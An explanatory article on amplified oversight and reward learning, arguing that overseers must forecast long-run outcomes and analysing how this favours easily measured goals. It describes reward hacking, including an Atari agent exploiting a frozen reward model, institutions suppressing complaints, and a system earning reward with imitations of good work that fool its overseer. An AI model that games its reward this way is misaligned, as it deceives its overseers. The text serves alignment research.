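# Forecasting as the limit on amplified evaluation of long-run outcomes

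## What are amplified evaluation and long-run outcomes?

Amplified evaluation is a family of methods for training AI systems in which the judge of a system's work gets help from other AI systems. The judge's scores are the training signal, so the system learns to do whatever the assisted judge approves of. Researchers proposed these methods for work that people cannot judge well alone, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit network. The literature calls the judge the overseer, which can be a single person, a team, or people and AI systems working together. A long-run outcome is an effect of an action that appears only after the overseer has fixed the score, often years later. For example, the overseer has to score a transit design before anyone can see whether the network will be crowded, empty or bankrupt in ten years.

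### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or the position on a board, takes an action, and gets back a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. In games, the rules supply the reward, such as the score in an Atari game or the result of a game of Go. Most useful tasks have no such built-in reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The designer would have to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple approximation often produces a robot that earns a high reward but does the task badly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues,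 2018) notes that the objective of a real-world task is available only indirectly, through the intentions of the person who wants it done.

The usual way round the difficulty is to take the reward from someone's judgement, and the best-known method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the 2017 version three processes ran side by side. The agent acted and produced recordings of its behaviour. A person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to give each moment of behaviour a number that would predict the person's picks, and the agent learned to maximise those numbers. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sums of the numbers over the two clips, the reward model puts the chance that the person prefers clip 1 at

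$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

Equal sums give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

The method worked well with little human effort. Contractors spent three to five seconds on a typical comparison, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time was enough for agents to learn most of a set of Atari games and simulated robot tasks without seeing the real score. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how anyone would write a reward by hand. *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024) notes that the method has since become one of the main ways companies try to make large language models behave as intended, and that people have long expected problems with it once the models are smarter than the people who rate them.

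A short clip is enough to judge a backflip because the viewer sees it succeed or fail more or less as it happens. Leike and colleagues based their research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour behind it. They also listed things whose outcomes an unaided person cannot judge, including machine code, a corporate network and the introduction of a new gene into an existing ecosystem, which was their example of an action with delayed effects. Machine code is hard to judge because there is too much of it for a person to take in, and help with reading would solve that, but the effects of introducing the gene have not happened yet when the person has to judge them.

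### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to build a training signal for tasks that no person can perform or judge as a whole. A human works with several copies of the current model, and the model learns to match the team's output. The human then works with copies of the improved model, and the process repeats.

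The defence of a computer network, the example in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), shows the steps. Nobody can judge every detail of a large network's security. A person can, however, say whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, and can split the whole job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways in which the two might interact. With some intermediate questions filled in, training goes like this:

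1. The person labels single log lines, and the model learns to label them the same way.
2. The person takes a slightly larger question, such as whether anyone attacked a particular server last night, and splits it into questions about log lines. Copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers.
3. The model trains on the larger question together with the combined answer, until it can answer such questions directly.
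4. The person moves on to a group of servers, with copies of the improved model as assistants, and the cycle repeats.

At every round the team is a little better than the model alone, so the model can learn from it. If all goes well, the final model approximates the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of the person. It doesn't have to reason the way the team did, because splitting tasks into parts only generates training data.

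For this to work, the person must be able to coordinate several copies of the model so that together they outperform one copy. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarises the scheme, adds that amplification, where the team outperforms the model, and distillation, where the model learns to match the team, must both preserve what the person cares about. It also assumes that at least some human experts can keep improving in this way without reaching a ceiling.

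The original evidence for this was modest. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a graph, with a hand-written program standing in for the human. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. The experiments did not test whether people can split up messy real problems, as the paper acknowledges.

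The general idea has lasted better than the particular recipe. Leike and colleagues proposed a close relative in which trained assistants help the user evaluate the next agent, for instance by summarising the plot and checking the grammar of a novel it has written. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes "amplified oversight" the first step of its plan against misaligned AI. It sets a demanding standard, which is that feedback on an output should be as good as if the human understood all of the system's reasons for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages written by an AI system, but if a second system points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can quickly decide whether the flaw is real. Even a human whose feedback fully met the standard would have to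 forecast what happens after the parties sign.

### Measures that stop working

When a task has no good training signal, designers tend to use a short-term proxy that usually correlates with what they want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe this as a matter of degree, in which a metric that can improve a system is used so much that further optimisation achieves nothing or does harm. In an Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce, researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's estimate of the agent's performance kept rising while the actual game score collapsed. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score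 in a way the designers would reject if they understood it.

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 and 2018 papers, extended the worry from single agents to whole societies in *What failure looks like* (2019). Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can experiment with many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether a vote for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick result separates good help from bad. Christiano gives other pairs: reported life satisfaction and an actually good life, fewer reported crimes and fewer crimes, wealth on paper and effective control over resources. The first goal in each pair is easier to measure and already easier to pursue. He argues that machine learning widens the gap because it can try a huge number of strategies and search for those that improve the measurement.

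Christiano expects institutions to respond with proxies, which will work for a while. A police force, for example, sets out to reduce complaints and raise the public's sense of security. Eventually the easiest way to do so is to hide its failures and suppress the complaints. Christiano expects no clear moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for some time. This story comes from the first part of the post, which argues from incentives and offers no measurements, and critics dispute how likely the story is. One can accept its core claim without the rest. That claim, which can be called measurability bias, is that optimisation favours goals that are easy to measure over equally important goals that are hard to measure.

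Christiano proposed amplification as a possible remedy, and the 2018 paper already presented it as a way to rely less on simple, inaccurate proxies. The method has no external score to game. The human implicitly defines a good answer by choosing sub-questions and weighing the replies, so considerations that nobody can count still affect the training signal. An amplified overseer could ask what Bob cares about, what Alice has done in office, and where the two conflict. Christiano told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he hopes the overseer will stay smarter than the AI throughout training, even as the human's part in the work becomes minimal. If such an overseer can recognise a false sense of security, a police force's AI gains nothing by creating one.

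### Observing, predicting and valuing

An AI system might advise a research funder on which of several hundred proposals to back each year. The grants pay off or fail over fifteen years. A typical medical grant might produce papers by year three and a clinical trial by year eight, and by year fifteen a treatment is either in use or not. A programme officer, assisted by copies of the system, scores its recommendations, and the system learns from those scores. The officer settles each score within a few weeks of the recommendation, and the moment when the score is settled is the evaluation time.

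To reach a score, the officer has to observe, predict and value. The officer can observe whatever exists at evaluation time: the proposal, the budget, the applicants' earlier papers, the system's stated reasons. Assistants help greatly with this because they can read every cited paper and rerun the statistics. The officer has to predict what does not exist yet, such as whether the compound will work in people or whether a rival team will get there first. Valuing means deciding how much the predicted results are worth, for example how a cure for a rare disease compares with a small gain against a common one, or whether a result in year fifteen should count for less than the same result in year three.

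A single score doesn't show whether it rests on observation, prediction, or a value judgment. An officer who marks down a malaria project may think the pilot data weak, the odds poor, or the money better spent on another disease, and the system receives the same low number in each case. The transit example in the 2018 paper also mixes the three. To compare two designs, it asks how many people use the current system (observation), how many are likely to use the new one (prediction), and how to trade off immediate costs against distant ones (value). The paper's reason for not training on how transit systems turn out is that each new data point would take ten years to arrive. Splitting up the question avoids that wait, but the sub-questions still include the forecast of future ridership, in smaller pieces.

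### Outcomes that come late and outcomes that no one records

Some long-run outcomes are hard to score only because they haven't happened yet. Nobody knows on the day of an operation whether the patient will be alive in ten years, but a registry can record the answer then. Other outcomes will never have a clear record. Suppose a government reforms its local councils, and the question is whether the reform left citizens better able to govern themselves. Turnout figures, surveys of trust and counts of public meetings are all relevant, but a council could raise any of them without citizens gaining much. Another thirty years of such data still wouldn't settle the question.

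The funder faces both kinds of outcome, often from the same grant. There will eventually be records of whether a drug won approval, how many people took it and how long they lived, but not of whether the grant made its field better at choosing questions or what the rejected proposals would have produced.

The line can be hard to find because an existing record may measure something other than the outcome of interest. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019) discusses a model that was supposed to predict strokes. Its data showed who had access to medical care, went to a doctor, got the right tests and ended up with a billing code on their chart, rather than who had suffered a stroke. The model largely learned to pick out people who use health care a lot. Waiting ten years for more of those codes would have given a researcher a better estimate of the wrong outcome.

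Christiano's voter faces both problems. The society that follows Alice's election arrives late, and no official record will show whether it was the one Bob wanted. The programme officer gets some correction, because approvals and survival figures will show where the predictions were off, though perhaps long after the system has finished training. But if the officer also believed that a grant would teach a field to ask better questions, no figure will confirm or refute that belief, and even in year fifteen someone will have to judge whether it was right.

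## Why must an amplified overseer forecast outcomes it cannot yet see?

The reward for a learning agent has to capture the overseer's own evaluation of an action's long-term consequences, because nobody can feasibly wait for them to happen. The programme officer could avoid predicting anything by waiting fifteen years and scoring each grant on what it achieved, but that cannot be the general solution. Paul Christiano makes this argument in *Thoughts on reward engineering*, an essay about turning a person's preferences into a reward, and Shah (2019) summarises it in *Alignment Newsletter #43*. Christiano counted this among the straightforward problems of designing a reward, but Shah pointed out that only the idea is easy and that the training it requires could be very hard.

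### Trial and error over forty years

Someone who cares only about human happiness may still want an AI system to advance basic science, because the science may one day improve cancer treatment. Christiano argues that no agent can learn arbitrarily long dependencies by acting and waiting for the reward. In principle, an agent rewarded for human happiness could discover the connection by funding some biology and eventually finding that happiness had gone up, but he asks the reader to imagine training one over forty years.

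A funder can run several hundred grants at once, so one round of trial and error could produce hundreds of results. But they would all arrive after forty years, and the effect of the agent's first adjustment would show only after eighty. It would also be hard for the agent to work out which decisions to repeat, because if people are happier in year forty, any of thousands of earlier decisions could be responsible.

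Current training covers periods far shorter than forty years. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that developers will not run reinforcement learning over year-long stretches of activity, and that the limit is perhaps "a week or a month at most". He was making a different point, that training on such short tasks is more likely to teach a model to chase reward within the week than to pursue ambitions over decades. But if his estimate is right, even the papers that a grant produces by year three come much too late to be used in training.

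An AI system might become good at long projects by learning general skills on short tasks. The people who landed on the moon had never trained on moon landings, and they had the same kind of brain that humans have had for millennia. This is a good reason to doubt that long-run competence requires long-run training, but it doesn't solve the overseer's problem. The funder still has to give each recommendation some reward during training, and if that reward depends only on what happens in the first month, a more skilful system will get better at producing good first-month results.

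### Planning in coarse steps

A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested that the forty-year case might be less hopeless than it looks. People plan the next day or week in detail and the next decade in outline, and an AI system could likewise treat a forty-year project as a game in which each year is one move. The commenter thought this might be related to hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns large actions made up of smaller ones, and said Christiano's solution also seemed acceptable.

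Coarse steps make it easier to work out which decisions mattered, because a forty-year plan contains only forty decisions at one a year, compared with more than 14,600 at one a day. But the plan still takes forty years to carry out in the real world. An agent can carry it out faster in a simulation, but the simulation then has to predict how the world would respond.

Britain's climate policy, an example in *a practical guide to long term planning*, shows coarse planning in practice. The Climate Change Act 2008, as Parliament amended it in 2019, commits the country to net zero emissions by 2050, a plan of roughly forty years. The Climate Change Committee recommends medium-term targets, called carbon budgets, that look 5 to 15 years ahead. The government then works out which policies could meet those targets and what it has to do soon. Once a budget period is over, anyone can check whether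 the country met the budget, but nobody can yet check whether meeting it put the country on course for 2050. Dividing the plan into stages has moved the forecast into the choice of stages, so an official whose bonus depends on meeting the budget is working towards the committee's forecast.

Researchers also have little agreement on how to choose stages for a learning agent. In a 2025 overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, Luo, Konidaris and colleagues report that it is still unclear what counts as good structure, or on which kinds of problem finding it would help.

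A more radical proposal is to build the reward from measured results that arrive soon. In a passage reproduced in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton imagine a user who asks an agent to improve their fitness, with a reward based on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For someone learning Spanish, the reward could be exam results. An agent can learn directly from these signals because they arrive within days or months. But choosing heart rate as a signal still requires predicting that improving it now will lead to better health at seventy. The designer makes that prediction once for all the agent's actions, while Christiano's overseer makes a new prediction for each action.

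### A reward that contains a forecast

Christiano proposes that the reward should reflect the long-run results the overseer expects from an action. This is foresight feedback, unlike hindsight feedback, which the overseer gives after seeing real or simulated results.

The system can carry out an action before the overseer scores it, so the overseer can take the short-term consequences into account. Christiano argues that any data a training process could use directly could just as well be given to the overseer. Suppose a grant's first laboratory experiment fails within the month. A reward tied to that experiment would fall, whatever the reason for the failure. A grant officer who reads the report and finds that someone contaminated a sample might hardly change the score. The officer has seen only the first month of results, so the score still depends on a forecast of the remaining fourteen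 years and eleven months.

The overseer can also forecast differences between actions, which is easier than forecasting totals. In Christiano's example, an overseer wants to know how a cup of coffee affects Alice. It could estimate her happiness in a year if she drinks it, estimate it again if she doesn't, and subtract. If each estimate is independently off by about 10 points, the difference is off by about 14, which is too large an error to detect the effect of one cup. Asking directly which choice is better, and by how much, avoids estimating everything else in Alice's life twice. Christiano uses this comparison in a game where two agents propose different actions and each is rewarded by the margin by which the overseer prefers its own. When neither agent can do better by changing its strategy, neither picks an action that is clearly worse than another it could have thought of.

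In most settings, only one of the two actions being compared can go ahead. The overseer sees early results for the coffee that Alice drank and has to guess what would have happened without it. Waiting doesn't remove the need to guess, because even in year fifteen the officer has to estimate what the rejected project would have achieved to judge whether the recommendation was good.

An amplified officer may need many assistants and several days to forecast the outcome of one proposal, whereas a programme can score a game of Go instantly. Christiano hopes that the overseer can score a small share of the agent's actions and that the agent can learn from the rest without scores, which he calls semi-supervised reinforcement learning. If the overseer takes ten times as much computation to run as the agent, it has to score fewer than one action in ten for the oversight to take less computation than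 the agent. Shah worried that a few evaluations may not contain enough information to determine the true reward, however well the learning algorithm uses them.

Christiano also accepts a more basic drawback, that the competence of the reward in some sense limits the competence of the learner. If the officer cannot tell which of two malaria proposals is better, both get the same score, and training does not reward the system for finding the difference. Christiano writes that reinforcement learning with an unaided human overseer will only ever produce human-level reasoning about long-term consequences. He sees no clear alternative to putting the forecast in the reward.

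He uses amplification to get past the human level. He treats good reasoning as a short-term task that people can supervise, then runs the reasoning for longer. An officer can check within minutes whether a pilot study was large enough to detect the effect it reports. A forecast made of ten thousand such steps, each of which a person could check, might be much better than any the officer could produce alone.

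### The best possible score

Some simple probability theory shows how far this improvement can go. Let $U$ be a number for how good the outcome of an action turns out to be, $a$ the action, and $I$ all the information within the overseer's reach at evaluation time, whether or not anyone has read it yet. The overseer chooses a score $S$ on the basis of $a$ and $I$. The average squared gap between the score and the eventual outcome splits into two parts:

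$$E[(U-S)^2 \mid a, I] = \mathrm{Var}(U \mid a, I) + \left(E[U \mid a, I] - S\right)^2$$

The variance $\mathrm{Var}(U \mid a, I)$ measures how widely the possible outcomes still differ, given everything the overseer could know. No choice of $S$ changes it. The other part is the overseer's own mistake, and it falls to zero when

$$S = E[U \mid a, I]$$

This quantity, the conditional expectation, is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the information $I$. It is the best score anyone can give at evaluation time. Amplification can move a weak judge towards it, for example by finding a relevant trial the officer had overlooked or by correcting the officer's arithmetic. Once the judge reaches it, more assistants make no difference. If the assistants run a new experiment before the score is due, its result becomes part of $I$ and the best possible score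 changes, but the improvement comes from the new observation.

A small example gives a sense of the sizes. Suppose that half of a funder's grants lead to a useful treatment, which counts as $+1$, and half do not, which counts as $-1$. Before anyone knows anything about a particular grant, the average outcome is 0 and the variance is 1. Within the weeks before evaluation time, a laboratory test comes back that is right 70% of the time. After a good result, the best forecast is

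$$0.7 \times (+1) + 0.3 \times (-1) = +0.4$$

and after a bad result it is $-0.4$. The law of total variance divides the original variance into the part that the forecast explains and the part that remains:

$$\mathrm{Var}(U) = \mathrm{Var}(E[U \mid I]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(U \mid I)]$$

$$1 = 0.16 + 0.84$$

A forecast that is always $+0.4$ or $-0.4$ has a variance of $0.4^2 = 0.16$, so it accounts for 16% of the variation in outcomes.

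An officer who ignores the test and gives every grant a 0 has an average squared error of 1. An officer who trusts the test completely, and gives $+1$ or $-1$, is exactly right 70% of the time and off by 2 the rest of the time, for an average squared error of 1.2, which is worse than ignoring the test. A well-amplified officer would notice how reliable the test is, give $+0.4$ or $-0.4$, and reach 0.84. Ten thousand more assistants would leave the error at 0.84, but a test that is right 90% of the time would allow forecasts of $+0.8$ and $-0.8$, which explain 0.64 of the variance and leave an error of 0.36.

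Explaining 16% of the variance is enough to raise a funder's success rate from 50% to 70% if the funder backs only the grants that do well on the 70% test.

### Good decisions and lucky outcomes

The remaining 0.84 would be a serious loss if the system needed to know how each grant turns out. But the system also acts before the outcome. When it recommends a grant, the most it can do is pick the one with the best prospects, and the best possible score ranks grants by exactly that. The law of iterated expectations makes this precise:

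$$E\big[\,E[U \mid a, I] \;\big|\; a\,\big] = E[U \mid a]$$

The best forecast of an action's outcome gives the action the same reward, averaged over all the information that might come in, as the outcome itself would. An agent therefore makes the same choices whether it maximises the forecast reward or the outcome reward.

Hindsight can even be a worse guide than a forecast. Suppose a system must choose between a grant with a 20% chance of producing a benefit of 100 and an 80% chance of producing nothing, and a grant that is certain to produce 15. The risky grant is worth 20 on average, so a funder who makes many grants and wants the largest total benefit should prefer it. But four times out of five it will produce nothing, and a judge who looks only at that outcome would mark the system down for a good choice.

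The effect on training depends on how the results become scores. If the reward is the benefit itself, the risky grant earns 100 or 0, which averages 20, and the system will eventually learn to prefer it. It will learn slowly, because single results have a standard deviation of 40, while the two grants' averages differ by only 5. Averaging the results of 256 risky grants reduces the typical error to 2.5, half that difference. A perfect forecaster would give the risky grant a score of 20 the first time.

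Rarer successes require many more grants. A grant with a 1% chance of a benefit of 2,000 is also worth 20 on average, but reaching the same precision would take about 6,300 such grants. Christiano singles out rare decisions with very high stakes as a case that nobody really knows how to handle, because the learner has so few samples.

If the judge instead compares the two grants in hindsight and just picks the better one, the safe grant wins 80% of the comparisons. In the preference formula used in the 2017 work on human feedback, an 80% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 points, so the reward model learns to value the safe grant more highly. More comparisons only make the model more certain of this error, because the picks record which grant won but not by how much. Christiano's version of comparison corrects the error by letting the overseer report the margin.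 The risky grant wins by 85 a fifth of the time and loses by 15 the rest of the time, so it leads by 5 on average.

The same example shows how much depends on the forecast's accuracy. The risky grant is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 15%. An officer who believes the chance is 14% will give it a score of 14, and the system will learn to recommend the safe grant every time. Because that officer's scores contain no noise, the training will look clean even though the system is learning to make the wrong choice.

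### What the delay costs

The officer who believes that 14% of risky grants succeed could have corrected that estimate by seeing the results, since about one in five would have succeeded. An overseer who gives only foresight feedback gets no such correction, so the mistake lasts throughout training.

The overseer may also know less than the agent, and its forecast can fully substitute for the outcome only if it has all the relevant information the agent has. If the system has noticed a sign of toxicity in the data that the officer missed, a grant the system expects to fail can still earn a high score. An officer choosing grants alone would sometimes miss such signs too, but training makes the problem worse because it reinforces any recommendation that scores well, including those that do so only because the officer missed something.

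Christiano's standard for a good reward allows for an overseer who cannot forecast far ahead. The reward should capture the overseer's preferences "for all that the agent can tell", meaning that if two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent should be unable to predict which one the overseer would prefer. A grant officer who cannot predict which of two grants will cure more people in year fifteen can meet this standard, provided that the system cannot predict it either.

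## Does judging by forecast bring back the bias towards what is easy to measure?

Judging by forecast partly brings back this bias. An overseer that scores actions by their expected results can give weight to goals that nobody records, which a fixed metric cannot do. But it will undervalue work on a goal if the early signs of progress are unreliable and it does not know what the work achieves. Goals that are hard to measure often have both problems.

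### Learning from recorded outcomes

Suppose the research funder cares equally whether its grants bring new treatments to patients and whether they help each field get better at choosing questions. To forecast treatments, the officer's assistants can use the funder's archive of 5,000 old grants to check which kinds of proposal led to approved drugs, drop the rules of thumb that failed, and count how often a forecast of 30% came true. But the archive contains nothing they can use to check forecasts about better questions. The assistants can still make these forecasts, but nobody can tell whether the outcomes they give a 30% chance happen 30% of the time.

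Missing records therefore make the forecasts worse and their errors harder to detect. Schools are a common example. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) lists life satisfaction, readiness for future jobs, curiosity and informed citizenship among the aims of education. These aims lie far in the future and often conflict. Grade averages and even college completion correlate poorly with them, so an assistant that learned from school records would become good at predicting grades but not necessarily at predicting whether education had achieved its aims.

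Arguing with a critic in 2021, Christiano thought long horizons were a smaller obstacle than goals that nobody can measure. If training can handle tasks lasting from one second to one month, it already spans six orders of magnitude, and two years is only about one more. He also thought it realistic to collect ten thousand historical examples of one-year plans. But he doubted that a model that can handle longer horizons would also handle unmeasurable goals. Skill at forecasting drug approvals three years ahead may well carry over to approvals fifteen years ahead, but it is little evidence of skill at forecasting whether a field will ask better questions.

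### What a careful score rewards

Even a forecaster who knows exactly how unreliable each sign is will favour the easier goal. For each goal, let $e$ be the amount of work the system puts into it and $c$ everything else that affects it, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The eventual value $v$ is the sum of the two. At evaluation time the overseer sees only an early sign $x$, which is the value plus some noise $n$:

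$$v = e + c, \qquad x = v + n$$

Doctors and economists call an early sign that stands in for a later outcome a surrogate. Its reliability $\rho$ is the share of its variation that comes from real differences in value rather than from noise:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+\mathrm{Var}(n)}$$

Suppose the sign for treatments has a reliability of 0.9 and the sign for better questions has a reliability of 0.1. The noise variances are then 1/9 and 9. If the overseer cannot see the work and assumes it amounts to $e_0$, its best forecast is

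$$S = e_0 + \rho\,(x - e_0)$$

One more unit of work on either goal raises the eventual value by 1, and raises the sign by 1 on average. But it raises the score by only 0.9 for treatments and 0.1 for better questions, so the score rewards work on treatments nine times as much even though the goals matter equally. If the overseer guesses $e_0$ correctly, its scores are right on average, but the reward for an extra unit of work doesn't change.

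Economists know this problem from the design of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In the simplest version of the model, where the tasks do not affect each other, the best bonus rate for a task is

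$$\alpha = \frac{B}{1 + r\,C\,\sigma^2}$$

Here $B$ is the value of an extra unit of effort to the employer, $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk, $C$ measures how fast extra effort becomes more costly, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measurement. With $B$, $r$ and $C$ all equal to 1 and noise of 1/9 and 9, the rates are 0.9 and 0.1, the same as the overseer's. The employer lowers the rate on the noisy task because a bonus that depends on luck makes the worker's income risky, and the worker wants compensation for that. The overseer lowers it to forecast accurately. In both cases the worker puts 0.9 units of effort into the less noisy task and 0.1 into the noisier one, when one unit of each would be best.

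The distortion can be more extreme when the tasks compete for the same hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a homeowner who hires a contractor. The owner can check whether the job finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. Any bonus for punctuality draws all the contractor's attention to it. The best contract is a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. It works because the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the owner asks. An overseer cannot copy this solution, because a system in training learns nothing from a constant score.

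### When the overseer can see the work

The unequal rewards are consistent with the earlier result that a perfect forecast gives an action the same average reward as its outcome would. That result assumed the overseer knew which action the system had taken, but the overseer above saw only the signs.

Suppose the overseer does see the work, and believes that each unit adds $b$ to the eventual value. The true figure is still 1. Its forecast becomes

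$$S = b\,e + \rho\,(x - b\,e)$$

On average, a unit of work now earns $b + \rho(1-b)$. If the overseer knows the true effect, so that $b = 1$, the reward is 1 for both goals and the bias disappears, however unreliable the signs are, because the overseer no longer has to infer the value of the work from them. If it believes the effect is only half its true size, so that $b = 0.5$, a unit earns 0.95 on treatments and 0.55 on better questions, and the ratio between them falls from nine to one to less than two to one.

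Amplification is meant to supply this knowledge. Assistants can read the system's plan for a doctoral programme, check what the system did, and look for reasons to expect that such a programme teaches good judgement. But when nobody has recorded whether past programmes met a goal, the assistants cannot get this knowledge from a table of past results.

The overseer also has to see the real work, and a convincing imitation may fool it. Suppose the system produces something that looks like a unit of good work but has no effect. An overseer with $b = 1$ expects a value of 1, sees a sign that averages 0, and lowers its forecast in proportion to the sign's reliability, $\rho$. The imitation earns $1-\rho$ on average, which is 0.1 for treatments and 0.9 for better questions, while real work earns 1 in both cases. Imitation therefore earns more reward per unit of effort if it takes less than a tenth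 of the effort of real work on treatments, or less than nine-tenths on better questions. The knowledge that removes the bias also makes reward hacking easier, especially for the goals that amplification was meant to protect.

The overseer's beliefs can also be too favourable. Where the sign is weak, nine tenths of the weight goes to what the overseer already believed. If it thinks mentoring schemes do twice as much good as they do, a unit of mentoring scores 1.9, and the system will learn to recommend mentoring over work that helps more.

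### The optimizer's curse

An overseer that cannot see the work could also restore the balance by taking both signs at face value, so that a unit of work earned 1 on either goal. It would then rely on the noise averaging out over many training examples. This goes wrong when something selects the best-looking of many options.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named the problem the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, a decision maker compares three options that are all truly worth 0. Each estimate is right on average but has random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment is about 2 with 30 options, 3.2 with a thousand, and 4.9 with a million. It shrinks when the true values of the options lie further apart. Smith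 and Winkler's *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) fixed a simulation error in their original figures, but this pattern remained.

Chance errors in the overseer's judgments average out over training, but consistent errors do not. If the overseer overrates every proposal that mentions young researchers, the system will learn to mention young researchers. A system that can try more actions will come across more of these errors.

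The optimizer's curse leads to worse decisions, as well as over-optimistic estimates, when some estimates are less reliable than others. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and not a bad decision, which is true when all the estimates are equally reliable. Suppose the officer has 15 proposals aimed at treatments and 15 aimed at better questions. True values vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the signs have the same reliabilities as before. The highest sign averages about 5.5 among the questions proposals and about 1.8 among the treatments proposals, so an officer who takes the signs at face value will nearly always back a questions proposal. The true value of that proposal averages about 0.55, compared with about 1.65 for the best-looking treatments proposal.

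The usual remedy, proposed independently by Smith and Winkler and in the Columbia post, is a Bayesian analysis that pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. Multiplying the signs by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 1.65 and 0.55, and the officer picks the right proposal. If every estimate is exactly the expected value given the available information, the curse disappears, no matter how many options there are.

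But this remedy is the same discounting that gave work on better questions only 0.1. One score cannot serve both purposes well, because an officer choosing among finished proposals should discount weak signs, while an overseer who wants to encourage the work behind such proposals should not, unless it can see and judge that work directly.

The remedy also requires the officer to know how unreliable each sign is. The archive shows this for treatments, but the officer has to guess it for better questions. If the officer multiplies the signs by 0.5 when 0.1 would be right, the best-looking questions proposal gets a forecast of about 2.7 and beats the treatments proposal, though it is worth a third as much. The funder would then mostly be backing proposals it overrates, while appearing to support better questions.

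### When optimising a proxy does harm

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell built a general model of this kind of failure in 2020. Neth explains the model and improves on its conclusions in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Neth calls the failure "proxy failure", a term from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, which is an attempt to give a single account of it across biology and human institutions.

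In the model, a list of features describes the world. True value depends on all of them, while the proxy depends on only some. Every feature uses up limited resources and has a lowest possible level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest level. If an omitted feature were above that level, one could reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on a feature in the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so it could not have been at its maximum. Neth shows that the results also hold for uncertain outcomes if each feature stands for an expected value, so they apply to an overseer that leaves some goals out of its forecasts.

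Neth's example has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True value is $x + y$, neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them so that

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The best result is $x = y \approx 3.32$, with a total of 6.64. Maximising $x$ alone leads to $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, which leaves a world that started at $(3, 3)$, with a total of 6, worse off and one that started at $(2, 2)$ slightly better off.

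Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell claimed that, under a plausible technical condition, optimising the proxy eventually lowers true value. Neth objects that their theorem guarantees harm only if the features the proxy omits can fall far enough, and that the condition wrongly excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a simpler condition. At least one omitted feature must be above its minimum today, and every reachable world where that feature is at its minimum must be worse than today's. Maximising the proxy is then bound to end in a worse world. Neth gives the example of a university department that counts publications. Its papers have some significance now, and no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing that significance.

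A forecasting overseer would usually give the hard goal a low weight rather than none, and the theorem does not cover that case. Neth's example can be reworked using the rewards from the funder's two goals, where $x$ is the goal that is easy to forecast.

| What the overseer does | Reward per unit of $x$ | Reward per unit of $y$ | Result $(x, y)$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves $y$ out | 1 | 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |
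| Sees only the signs | 0.9 | 0.1 | (4.17, 1.00) | 5.17 |
| Sees the work, believes in half its effect | 0.95 | 0.55 | (3.66, 2.87) | 6.54 |
| Sees the work and knows its effect | 1 | 1 | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |

An overseer that sees only the signs still makes a world that started at $(3, 3)$ worse by 0.83, and the result is 1.47 below the best possible. Neth argues that finding and maximising the true value is worthwhile whenever doing so uses up less value than this 1.47 loss. In this example most of the benefit comes early, because an overseer that believes the work has only half its actual effect already recovers 1.37 of the 1.47.

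Neth also considers stopping when things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This needs someone who can tell whether true value is rising or falling, and Neth notes that the effects may come late. A funder following this rule could make things worse for fifteen years before the first results showed that it should stop. Neth's model describes where optimisation ends up but not how fast it gets there, and it leaves out strategic behaviour, so it cannot account for imitations of good work.

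### Goals that people pursue without an instrument

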